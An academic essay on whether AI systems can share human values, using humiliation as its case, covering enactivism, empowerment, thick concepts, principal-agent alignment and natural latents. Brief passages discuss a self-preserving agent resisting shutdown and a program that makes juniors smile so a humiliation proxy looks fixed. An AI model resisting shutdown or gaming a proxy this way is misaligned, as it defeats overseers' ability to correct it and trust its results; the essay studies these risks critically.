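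Haugeland explained the phrase differently in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. A scientist whose theory conflicts with her measurements has to care about the conflict and try to resolve it. Someone who didn't give a damn about it could not be a scientist. If long effort fails, she must be willing to give up the theory, even if it is her life's work. For Haugeland, then, caring is a matter of commitment and responsibility. The head nurse shows it when she decides that she ought not to carry out her manager's order for a public reprimand.

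Haugeland was "quite confident" that computational machines lack this capacity, because a machine cannot refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority. But his objection to John Searle's Chinese room, elsewhere in the interview, suggests a reply. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who understands no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules written in English. Haugeland objects that the man is only one part of the system, and that nobody claimed the part would understand. By the same reasoning, a processor that must execute its program could be part of a system that refuses a manager's request. Haugeland dismisses the suggestion that human refusal is just a higher-priority rule as "absurd, and even vile", but he doesn't explain why it is wrong.

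In his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, Haugeland also predicted that no system could understand talk about people without what he called ego involvement. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) raises two objections. A system might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and even if it had to simulate them, it could do so without having an ego at stake. For example, an actor can play a humiliated clerk while feeling very pleased with the performance. But the actor has presumably been humiliated at some point, so the example supports the claim about machines less than it seems to.

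### Making machines similar in kind

Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* applies enactivism to the design of AI. Cannon thinks most alignment research tries to specify the right objective, including Stuart Russell's proposal, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their choices. In his view, the difficulty comes earlier, in what a system takes to be relevant. For example, a system that got rid of humanity to solve climate change would have misunderstood the problem.

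Cannon argues that what has value for an entity depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. If beings of similar kinds share values, then an AI similar in kind to humans would share ours. He concludes that we should make AI as "ontologically similar" to humans as possible.

On this view, to have values an AI would need a physical body that places it somewhere in particular, a life within social and natural surroundings, and tools that extend what it can do. It would also have to be precarious and metabolising, which is the hardest requirement to meet. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) reports that engineers have found it difficult to build agents that physically produce and maintain themselves. Some researchers have turned to habits instead. A habit such as morning coffee sustains itself because each repetition makes the next more likely, and a robot's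 patterns of movement and perception might do the same. If such patterns can give a robot norms of its own, it could have values without a metabolism. The paper aims to model this mathematically but acknowledges that much of the modelling remains to be done.

The second stage of Cannon's argument is too strong. Humans are all the same kind of being and still disagree about fundamental values, so a being's kind can't settle its values by itself. Lenman's Uggles, with their passion for torture, are presumably living creatures too. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing, and mentions the nuclear weapons humans have built against one another. He suggests, more modestly, that similar beings would at least recognise the same problems. A machine that had needs and depended on others might see at once why the applause for the slow nurse was cruel. It would then understand the value better,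 but might still not share it. Cannon also notes that a machine made more like us would lose some of the tirelessness that made it useful.

### Can mortal machines learn to care?

Christov-Moore and colleagues try to define the relevant similarity in terms an engineer could use. They work in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to better results. Their agent has sensors that give it partial information about the world, a policy that selects actions, and actuators that carry them out. They add two conditions, with names borrowed from Martin Heidegger.

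**Being-in-the-world** means that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment, so events can change them. In most simulations, an agent can learn from a fall but cannot break an arm. **Being-towards-death** means that, unless it acts, the agent drifts towards terminal states in which nothing it does has any further effect. An agent that is mortal in this sense cannot restart after a failure, as agents in many simulations do.

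Such an agent needs to avoid terminal states over a long and unpredictable future. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it should therefore maximise its empowerment, which is roughly its control over its own future states. The standard definition comes from information theory:

*E*(*s*) = max [*H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A* is its action and *S′* is the state that follows. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and the maximum ranges over all the ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is high when the agent's actions could lead to many different states and it can predict which action leads where. A robot that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If its wheels jam, every action has the same result and its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the robot ends up in a random room whatever it does. In *Does Empowerment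 Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge also propose empowerment as the intrinsic value that enactive AI requires, provided the agent's existence is precarious.

Nothing so far gives the agent a reason to protect anyone else, but Christov-Moore and colleagues describe two ways it could come to care about others. First, other agents can expand or limit its future options, so it may benefit from keeping them healthy. Second, a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary around itself, because it controls even its own body imperfectly. It may therefore come to treat others who coordinate reliably with it as part of what it maintains.

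The first route leads to the ward manager, who avoids ridiculing nurses because they might resign, and who would stop bothering if replacements were plentiful. The second comes closer to concern for another's own sake, but it favours people who are reliable and well coordinated with the agent. The junior nurse who has just drawn up the wrong dose needs protection when he is least reliable.

Christov-Moore and colleagues draw their evidence for care from other groups' simulations and report no experiment of their own. In one simulation, an agent shared its world with a pet, and its only drive was to keep its possible paths of action varied. When the states it represented included the pet's, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more. In another simulation, two agents had to maintain their internal balance to survive. Agents did not help when they could only observe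 a partner's condition, but they did when the partner's departure from balance was also part of their own drive.

The second result is evidence that bodily need and the risk of death do not produce care by themselves. Something has to connect one agent's needs to the other's. The simulation's designers made this connection, and by the standard of Di Paolo and colleagues they had installed a value. Evolution may have made a similar connection in social animals, but then their care comes from their history of living together, and mortality only partly explains it.

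There is also a safety problem, because an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. Their answer assumes that a vulnerable agent would share our priorities. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes Blake Elias's worry that machines that can care might not care about us.

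### Whether the body has to be alive

*Desire homuncularism*, a talk based on a late change of mind by Daniel Dennett and on Terrence Deacon's work, argues for a functional version of the requirement, in which genuine caring has to be built from parts that themselves care in simpler ways. A corporation that replaces an employee still pursues profit, whereas a volunteer club's goals change with its members because the goals come from them. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive its members one by one, while altering a spreadsheet could satisfy the corporation's profit motive. Living bodies are structured like the club, since their parts actively maintain themselves. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, seems to lack this structure, and language models may lack it too.

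According to the talk, nothing in principle prevents a non-biological system from having this structure. An enactivist could agree but reply that any machine whose parts sustained themselves and one another would be alive in the sense that matters. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "living". Either way, the requirement rules out far more systems than ordinary functionalism does. The talk's point about safety is that a system that truly cares about its goals is more likely to fight for them than an indifferent one, which is more like a tool.

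Language models raise a more immediate difficulty. In the interview, Haugeland recalls a sentence from 1960, "The box was in the pen," that troubled machine translation for decades. To realise that the pen is a playpen, a translator has to pick out size from everything it knows about boxes and pens. Enactivists took machines' failures on such sentences as a sign that only a being with needs can tell what is relevant, but language models now handle ordinary sentences of this kind well. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that either the models are sense-makers without a biological body, or this competence never required sense-making.

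*Sense-Making Reconsidered* defends the first answer, treating language models as a new kind of sense-maker whose embodiment is technological. It argues that the second would undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience. That does not seem to follow. A dog may find its way home by smell and a car by satellite, but the car's success is no evidence that the dog could manage without its nose. The first answer also creates a problem for enactivists. A language model does not rebuild the machines it runs on, and misreading a joke does not endanger it. Calling it a sense-maker would mean giving up the link between significance and self-maintenance that the whole argument depended on.

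The second answer requires a smaller concession, but it weakens enactivists' claims about understanding. If a system without needs can pick out what is relevant in a conversation, it may also be able to tell which remarks will humiliate someone and explain why. Enactivists can still deny that the system shares the value, because nothing in the conversation is at stake for it.

### Humiliation and the ashamed body

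Humiliation seems to support the bodily view. When a senior colleague mocks a junior nurse in front of a patient, the nurse's face burns, he looks at the floor and he wants to be somewhere else. He does not decide to react this way, and knowing that the remark was unfair may not stop it. If the head nurse winces too, it is because her own body has been through the same thing.

Yet the remark does not threaten his metabolism. To apply Di Paolo and colleagues' definition, we need another fragile process that sustains itself. His standing as a competent nurse may be one. Colleagues trust him with difficult tasks, he does them well, and so they keep trusting him. Ridicule can disrupt this process, because people who have laughed at him may give him less to do, and he may become too nervous to do it well. Di Paolo and colleagues allow for such identities when they describe how social norms and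 language give people a self beyond the metabolic one. The two selves can conflict, as they did for men who risked death in a duel to avoid disgrace.

A language model has no face that can burn with shame, and its continued existence does not usually depend on its standing with a user. On the enactive view, it therefore does not share the head nurse's value, whatever it writes about dignity. Whether it could still understand shame is partly an empirical question, and studies of people who lack a particular feeling, and of valence in language models, are relevant to it.

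The octopus poses the opposite problem. It works to stay alive, so it meets the enactive conditions for having values, but nobody taught it what counts as making a fool of oneself. A living body may be necessary for feeling humiliated, but the junior nurse also had to learn what a nurse should be able to do and whose laughter matters.

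## The view that values are learned by taking part in human practices

The junior nurse learned what humiliation is without being given a definition. At school and on the wards, he saw who winced at which jokes, and colleagues told him when a remark had gone too far. Some philosophers think a person can learn what a value covers only by taking part in a practice in this way, or at least by trying to see the practice as its participants do. The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, which John McDowell and Bernard Williams applied to ethics.

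### Description plus attitude

A thin evaluative concept, such as "bad", evaluates something but describes little about it. A thick evaluative concept, such as "humiliating", both describes and evaluates. If a patient says that the ward round was bad, we know that she disapproves of it, but if she says it was humiliating, we also know roughly what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers have hoped such concepts would show whether facts and values are sharply distinct.

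One way to keep description separate from evaluation is to split each thick concept into a part for each. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, gives R. M. Hare's version, in which to call something by a thick term is to say that it has certain descriptive qualities and that one approves or disapproves of it because of them. The "because" is essential. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that "tactful" can't just mean "has feature T and is good", since calling an act tactful implies that T is what makes it good. On this pattern, a humiliating act might be one that makes someone look small in front of others and is bad because it does so.

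Allan Gibbard invented a tribe called the Kumi to illustrate the split between the descriptive and evaluative parts of a moral term's meaning. The Kumi call killing an outsider in the face of danger "gopa", and conclude that they should glory in it. A visitor or a machine could apparently learn to identify gopa acts without glorying in them. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), if the two parts can be separated in this way and the results can be true or false, a computer could in principle work on problems stated in thick moral language.

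Hare and Gibbard are non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements mainly express attitudes and do not report moral facts. But the split doesn't require non-cognitivism. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, calls everyone who accepts the split a separationist, including those who think the evaluative part is a concept like "good" that can be true of things. Kirchin himself rejects the split.

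### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell argued that we can't always make the split. He imagined someone observing a community from outside, who neither shares its admiration for certain acts nor tries to make sense of it. If a value word has a separate descriptive part, this observer should be able to learn that part and predict how the community will apply the word to new cases. Blomberg reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

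1. People use at least some value words to make real judgements, which can be correct or incorrect.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any word used in this way picks out a natural kind, meaning a group of things that belong together whatever anyone values.
3. The outside observer could, in principle, learn to apply any word that picks out a natural kind.
4. But there is at least one value word, used to make real judgements, that the observer could not learn to apply.

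It follows that non-cognitivism is false. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which McDowell supports with an idea Simon Blackburn later named shapelessness. However long a list we make of the things a value word applies to, there may be no way to group just those things without using evaluative terms. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in value unless they differ in some other way, but that doesn't guarantee that all acts with the same value are alike in some other way.

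Humiliation seems to fit this view. A consultant shouting at a nurse, a team giving a slow colleague a trophy for speed, and a kind stranger finishing a stammerer's sentences can all humiliate, but these acts have little in common physically. A speech that makes fun of a popular nurse at her leaving party may match most descriptions of humiliation, even though she enjoys it.

Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* makes the same argument about courage. If we describe courageous acts as those that show strength and determination in the face of conflict, then a man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace is courageous. We could require an appropriate kind of determination, but deciding what is appropriate is itself evaluative, so the description would no longer be separate from the evaluation.

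These examples show only that some short descriptions fail. A thousand-page description that covered what the audience knew and what the victim hoped they thought of her might do much better. McDowell needs a reason to think that no description could succeed.

### Rules, training and the lion

*Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (McDowell, 1984) begins with the idea, which people find natural, that learning a word is like signing a contract. Once we understand the word, its meaning obliges us to use it in certain ways. On this view, the right answers about what counts as "humiliating" are already fixed for all future cases, like rails laid into the distance, and a learner only has to get on to them.

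Croom illustrates the difficulty with the example of a child, Jones, who has correctly solved several sums involving numbers below 57. We say that Jones understands "plus", but his answers fit equally well with "quus", a rule invented by Saul Kripke that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. They also fit infinitely many other rules, including one that gives 7 instead of 5. If Jones now says that 67 + 92 is 7 and insists that he is carrying on as before, his earlier answers don't contradict him.

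Jones can't have a list of every sum in his mind to settle which rule he learned, because the list would never end. A few sums followed by "and so on" would help only if he already knew how to go on. His disposition to give certain answers can't settle it either, because if the rule were whatever he was disposed to do, he could never make a mistake. Croom concludes, following Wittgenstein and McDowell, that going on correctly depends on a shared practice. People enter it through training, and it rests on needs, purposes and reactions they have in common. On this account, the trophy counts as another case of humiliation because people with the relevant training see it that way.

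But the argument applies to every word, including "plus" and "red", so it can't show that value words are especially hard for outsiders. We trust a calculator with sums it has never done before, though it has had no upbringing. Blomberg adds that the argument also undermines the third premise, since past uses of a word for a natural kind don't settle its future uses either. Croom replies that critics like Blomberg neglect McDowell's real target, the idea of a mental mechanism that latches on to rules fixed independently of us. That may be so, but it gives no extra reason to believe that the observer would fail with "humiliating" in particular.

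Wittgenstein's best-known remark on these matters is "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." It comes soon after a passage in the *Philosophical Investigations* about travellers who master the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still don't understand its people. On the usual reading, we would know the lion's words but not the life in which he used them. Davidson would have disagreed, since he thought we could translate the lion only if he shared many of our values.

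Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion seems too strong, even on Croom's account of practices. A lion gets hungry and has young, so we could probably understand his complaint that hyenas had taken his food. We would have more trouble understanding whatever he had in place of humiliation, if he had anything. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, since it has our words for insult and apology but has never needed food.

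### Blackburn's reply and the sympathetic outsider

Non-cognitivists can escape McDowell's conclusion in several ways. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson would deny that people use value words to make real judgements, but then nobody could be correct in calling the trophy cruel. Blackburn instead denies that such judgements have to pick out a natural kind. He groups moral judgements with our goals and concerns, which can respond to a very mixed set of things. Humour seems to work like this. Funny things have little in common apart from making people laugh, but few of us would conclude that funniness exists independently of anyone's sense of humour.

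Blackburn also holds that moving from a description to a moral verdict requires moral standards, which knowing the meanings of words doesn't supply. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes his remark that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". A surgeon who describes a public dressing-down as character-building may understand English perfectly well. (The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment draws on a similar intuition.) According to Roberts, Blackburn even denies that there are any thick concepts. In his view, there are only loaded terms, and the attitude they convey is not part of the concept.

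This protects non-cognitivism from the argument, but it doesn't help McDowell's observer. If what unites humiliating acts is how people react to them, an observer who doesn't try to understand those reactions will have great trouble predicting the next case.

Hare thought that the observer could predict how others would use the word. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but can recognise the people whom others call kind. Hare thought this person could easily predict that others would also call a newcomer with slightly different qualities kind. Blomberg objects that Hare simply assumes that "kind" has a descriptive sense for the hard-bitten person to use. The hard-bitten person also differs from the original observer, because he knows what other people esteem and expects them to esteem similar things, so he already partly understands their attitude.

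McDowell said explicitly that someone could master a value word without sharing the community's admiration. His doubts were about an observer who doesn't even try to understand that admiration. Williams similarly allowed for a sympathetic observer who follows a people's use of a concept, anticipates new uses and joins in their discussions without adopting their values. An anthropologist among people who fight duels might learn which remarks call for a challenge and correctly predict that returning a letter unopened will count as an insult, yet still think duelling is foolish. The skilled bully understands humiliation in the same way.

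Croom thinks mastery of moral concepts requires a moral upbringing and a shared perspective. The example of the anthropologist suggests that this is too demanding, unless her upbringing in her own culture is what makes her understanding possible. That is a serious possibility, because every anthropologist has had an upbringing.

Kirchin's account helps explain what she has to learn. He thinks thick concepts are wholly evaluative and differ from thin ones in being more specific. He also argues that the same concept can express approval in one case and disapproval in another. A football fan may call a rival team's 6–0 defeat humiliating with delight. An outsider who had learned "humiliating" as a description plus disapproval would misunderstand him. She would have to know why looking small in front of others matters to people, since that explains both the fan's delight and the head nurse's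 concern.

Roberts argues that McDowell's remarks were about evaluation in general, not just thick concepts, and that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split must hold that all evaluative concepts lack a non-evaluative shape. If so, the anthropologist can't treat a few words as special cases and work out the rest from plain descriptions. Even to predict what people will call "good", she needs a broad sense of what they care about, though she doesn't have to care about it herself.

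### Whether a pattern-learner could do it

Roberts doesn't think the disentangling argument defeats every attempt to split thick concepts, and Väyrynen is even more sceptical about what shapelessness can show. Väyrynen distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that the meaning of a value word includes no non-evaluative description of the things it covers. Non-cognitivists can accept this, as Blackburn does. The stronger is that all the actual and possible things the word covers have no real non-evaluative similarity, whether or not the word's meaning mentions it. Only the stronger claim would threaten non-cognitivism, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. McDowell said he was only removing a prejudice against the idea.

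Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness isn't unique to values. The states that count as pain or belief may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological terms. Functionalists accept this because they expect different physical states to play the same role. If shapelessness has no dramatic consequences for the mind, it is hard to see why it would for value.

Väyrynen says that a pattern too complex for language or thought would still be a shape. A concept can therefore lack a short definition and still be learnable from examples. Most people can tell their friends' faces apart at a glance, but few could write down what distinguishes them. LaCroix describes how early AI systems relied on rules written out by programmers and broke down in messy situations. Neural networks, which adjust large numbers of internal settings in response to examples, can capture knowledge that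 people find difficult to put into rules.

If humiliation has a complicated non-evaluative shape, a system that has seen enough cases should recognise new kinds. If it has no such shape, the system should do well on cases that resemble its examples and badly on cases that share only an evaluative point with them. Researchers could test this, for example, by leaving every case involving praise out of the training examples and checking whether the system recognises the trophy.

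Whether success would refute McDowell depends on how we read him and on what the system learned from. On the demanding reading, which is closer to Croom's, only someone brought up in a practice can extend its concepts. A language model that reliably recognised new kinds of humiliation would refute that, because no one has brought it up in the relevant sense. On the more modest reading, nobody can extend the concept from value-free descriptions alone, without trying to make sense of people's concerns. The model's success wouldn't refute this, because its training text is full of those concerns, for example in novels that show why a character blushes and in letters to advice columns about what a sister-in-law said at a wedding. The model may have learned what instances of humiliation have in common from the material that McDowell's observer ignores.

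Testing the modest reading would require training a system on neutral descriptions of who moved, spoke or laughed, with each scene labelled humiliating or not. Providing the labels would be fair, since McDowell's observer can also hear people use the word. If the system then correctly labelled many new kinds of scene, that would be strong evidence against McDowell, but not conclusive, because his claim covers every possible case. He could also reply that the system had worked out the participants' concerns for itself in order to label the scenes. Researchers can investigate this reply by looking for value concepts inside such systems.

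The modest reading is more plausible and closer to what McDowell wrote. It leaves open whether a machine could understand a value from a record of human practices without taking part in them.

### Whether alignment requires language

Someone who takes part in a practice can also ask questions. LaCroix's case for the necessity of linguistic communication starts from what economists call the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The ward manager faces this problem when he puts a surgeon in charge of training juniors. The argument has three premises:

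1. Aligning AI systems with human values is a principal–agent problem.
2. Principal–agent problems are fundamentally about missing information, rather than conflicting values.
3. Language is uniquely good at transferring information, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

LaCroix supports the second premise with a result from economic theory. If the agent has no private information, the principal can offer a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even when the two want different things. Missing information can cause failure even when they want the same thing. For example, if the principal picks a number and both players win if the agent guesses it, the agent will probably guess wrong.

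The second premise holds only if alignment means getting the right conduct. A manager who knew everything could fine the surgeon for each humiliating remark, and the surgeon would presumably stop. But he would care no more about the juniors than before, and he might start again once the fines ended. The manager also needs the power to impose the contract. LaCroix acknowledges that the result comes from an idealised model, and it would be unwise to rely on it with a system that could evade any penalty.

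The third premise doesn't show that language is necessary, because there are other ways to get information. A recording would show the manager how the surgeon behaves when the manager is away, and engineers can examine the inside of a program. Language is also easy to misuse, since the surgeon can falsely tell the manager, in detail, that he never makes fun of anyone.

LaCroix separately argues that designers of learning systems still specify in advance what the system should maximise, and that this fixed target may not keep up with changing values. A system could instead infer people's objectives from their behaviour, but many objectives would explain the same behaviour. LaCroix compares this to the problem of rule-following and concludes that people need to tell the system what they value.

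The comparison is a problem for his conclusion because words can be misread too. "Don't humiliate anyone" doesn't settle whether the trophy counts, and neither does a longer instruction if the listener interprets it in an unexpected way. Wittgenstein held that explanations eventually run out and people then rely on shared reactions. Minds that already react alike can communicate a great deal through language, but it is much less clear that language can make up for a lack of shared reactions.

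LaCroix also makes a weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, which is convincing. An observer may learn as much from one sentence about why the trophy hurt as from months of watching the staff. LaCroix is pessimistic about language models, whose output he considers literally meaningless, a view Goldstein and Levinstein would dispute. But he allows that a merely functional understanding of communication might be enough to address some kinds of misalignment. He adds that a future model that understood language and was better aligned would support his claim. Such a model would fit the claim, but the real test is whether anyone could align a complex system without language.

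### From preferences to the standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls preference, the usual stand-in for values in AI research, an extremely thin concept. Preferring something could mean being disposed to choose it, liking it, or judging in its favour after consideration. A system that doesn't know why a person prefers one option to another has little basis for ranking new options in ways the person would endorse.

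The paper therefore treats preferences as products of people's reasons and values. It proposes that a person makes a decision in three stages. She first **evaluates** the options, using a separate procedure for each concept, such as honesty or helpfulness. She then **commensurates** the results, weighing them against one another as far as she can. Finally she **decides**. When the head nurse sees the wrong dose, she judges that speaking up at the bedside would be quick and safe but humiliating, and that talking in the office would be kind but slow. If the injection is seconds away, safety outweighs everything else and she speaks up. A record of her choices would show that she corrected someone publicly one day and privately another, but not that she cared about humiliation both times.

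The weighing stage can also fail to produce a ranking. The paper's example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Some people in this position can't say that either option is better, or that the two are equally good. A utility function like Lewis's *U* can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

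According to the paper, we also can't treat thick concepts as simple features to add up. Judging whether an action was helpful means estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Judging whether a remark was humiliating seems at least as complicated, because it depends on what the victim believes the audience now thinks of her. The paper suggests that language models could supply approximate versions of such concepts, because they learn how people use the words. It also suggests that researchers could build these versions into more structured models of human decisions.

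*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an AI system with the standards that suit its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant. If the ward manager asked it for a message ridiculing a nurse, his wish would not be decisive, and the nurse's interests would already have helped shape the standards.

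This fits the idea that people learn values in practices, because roles such as nurse and teacher come with standards that people learn on the job. But the standards use thick concepts too. An assistant that has to be respectful must still work out whether the trophy was respectful. It might also follow the standards as staff follow a norm out of habit, without caring about anyone's dignity. And roles can have bad standards. On a ward where surgeons have always taught by ridicule, staff may consider someone a good teacher because people remember their insults for years. Negotiation could change that standard, provided the juniors feel able to say in front of the surgeons that the insults humiliate them.

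## The view that values are defined inside a model of the world

If the juniors do say that the insults humiliate them, the ward manager hears their words and sees their faces, but he has to infer the humiliation itself. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are mostly about latent variables. People care about friends, trees and the happiness of strangers, all of which their minds infer from light and sound. On this view, what a person values depends partly on her model of the world, and another mind may have a very different model.

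### The pointers problem

Wentworth represents a person as an idealised agent with a model of what causes what. The model consists of variables *X*, of which the agent observes a few and infers the rest. A utility function *u* gives a number to each way the variables could turn out, and the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*E*[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

*E* is a probability-weighted average, as in Lewis's formula for Karl. "Do" means that the agent takes the action instead of just learning that it happened. But Lewis's *U* applies to complete ways the world might be, while *u* applies to the world as this agent's model describes it.

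The agent cares about the true values of its latent variables, not only its estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, without ever finding out whether this is true. The agent can even care about people it has never thought of, because its model fills in details only when a decision requires them.

When someone tries to help, their estimates can differ from the true values. Suppose that 30 of the 100 juniors in a hospital feel humiliated. Six of them (20%) smile anyway, and 63 of the other 70 (90%) smile. A manager who knows these figures and sees a junior smile should put the chance that she is humiliated at 6/69, or about 8.7%. For a junior who isn't smiling, the chance is 24/31, or about 77%. Across all 100 juniors, his estimates average 30%, which is correct.

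Now suppose he asks a program to reduce humiliation, and it makes everyone smile, perhaps by linking smiles to the holiday rota. If he doesn't know about this, he gives each person an 8.7% chance of being humiliated, and his estimate for the hospital falls from 30% to 8.7%. But he values an actual reduction in humiliation, and 30 people are as humiliated as before. If he does find out, smiles are no longer evidence about humiliation, and his estimate goes back to 30%.

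In this example, the program at least has a true figure to aim at. *The Pointers Problem* also considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. A program that adopted her model of the world to help her would make bad predictions, since there are no ghosts. If it used a better model, that model would have no variable for their happiness. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another mind's model corresponds to the latent variables a person cares about.

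Asking her doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI system shows her pictures of possible futures and she ranks them, it may learn that she objects to mass graves only when they appear in the news. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their effects, and some actions may have no place in her model at all, just as genetic engineering would have had no place in a premodern thinker's.

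There is less doubt that humiliation exists than that ghosts do, because something does happen to a junior nurse when a surgeon mocks him. But the word may cover several things, such as shame at his own mistake, anger at the surgeon and fear for his job. A mind that modelled these separately might have no variable that matched the head nurse's variable for humiliation.

### Ontological crises

A person can run into the same trouble just by improving her own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything in its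 model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because builders want changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about an input signal may manipulate the signal, as in the smiling hospital example.

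He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent has a utility function *U* over the old states. We look for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and the agent then uses *U*(φ(*s*)) as the utility of each new state *s*. A computer searches for this map and one in the opposite direction, so that each model's predictions can be reproduced as closely as possible using the other. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five. The best map from ten runs matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

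De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally impractical for large models. The method also seems to offer no way to conclude that a value was based on a mistake. The map has to match every new state with old ones, so if every state in the old model contained ghosts, the method would assign some level of happiness for ghosts to every state of a world without them.

He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. People had to apply an old concept to a case nobody had in mind when they formed it, though nothing had vanished from anyone's model. Sotala guesses that the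 change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little by it and travellers gained a great deal. To reason like this, people had to know why they cared about owning land, which they couldn't have learned from a record of their preferences. If the head nurse learned that humiliation was really three different states, she could similarly ask which of them had made ridicule seem so bad.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

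The hopeful answer to the pointers problem is that many of our concepts are more like "tree" than "ghost". An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tells you about others. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) describes the general hypothesis that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural", meaning that they follow patterns in the physical world that a wide variety of minds would probably also find if they had to predict that world.

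Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for two idealised agents, Alice and Bob. The agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as the left and right halves of a container of gas, but may use different latent variables to do so. Each agent's latent variables must explain everything that connects the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who knew the values of Bob's variables could work out hers, whichever variables Bob uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent variable meets two conditions:

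- **Mediation:** once we know its value, the details of one part tell us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it in either half, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing about the positions of the molecules on the right from those on the left. Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each half because Bob might use the complete state of either one as his latent variable. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

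The redundancy condition is hard to meet, as the hospital figures show. Before the manager looks at a junior's face, his uncertainty about whether she is humiliated is 0.88 bits. Seeing whether she smiles reduces it, on average, only to 0.53 bits, and redundancy requires it to be close to zero. Pooling observations can help a great deal. One roll of a die is weak evidence about whether it is loaded, but 500 rolls almost settle the question, so Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. A ward where surgeons constantly ridicule juniors might be similar, because any large batch of observations, from sick leave to who speaks in meetings, would reveal the ridicule. A clerk's single humiliation, which he hides for the rest of his life, leaves too few traces. Under the theorem, "a ward where people get humiliated" is therefore more likely to be translatable than "he was humiliated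 on Tuesday".

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about observations, and it shows only that a translation exists. They would still have to find out which of their words match. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but it may not extend to very different minds, because babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

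*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases and dogs as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but does not work through any of them. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full-time.

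Readers of the post suggested harder cases. One proposed honesty, and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. The trap deceives the ants, but we don't normally think of it as communication. The reader worried that honesty might make sense only between agents at a similar level, so a much more capable AI system might not apply it to us. Another reader replied that "honesty" implies approval, which is partly why people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest. A third doubted that even "chair" is natural, since what chairs have in common is that one person can sit on them, and an octopus might see no reason to group a stool with an airline seat.

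A follow-up post, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, stresses that latent variables are relative to an environment. Newly arrived aliens might lack our concepts at first but acquire some of them by looking around, if their senses picked up similar information. For language models, the environment is mostly text written by people, so what the models have to predict includes the novels and advice columns that McDowell's observer ignores.

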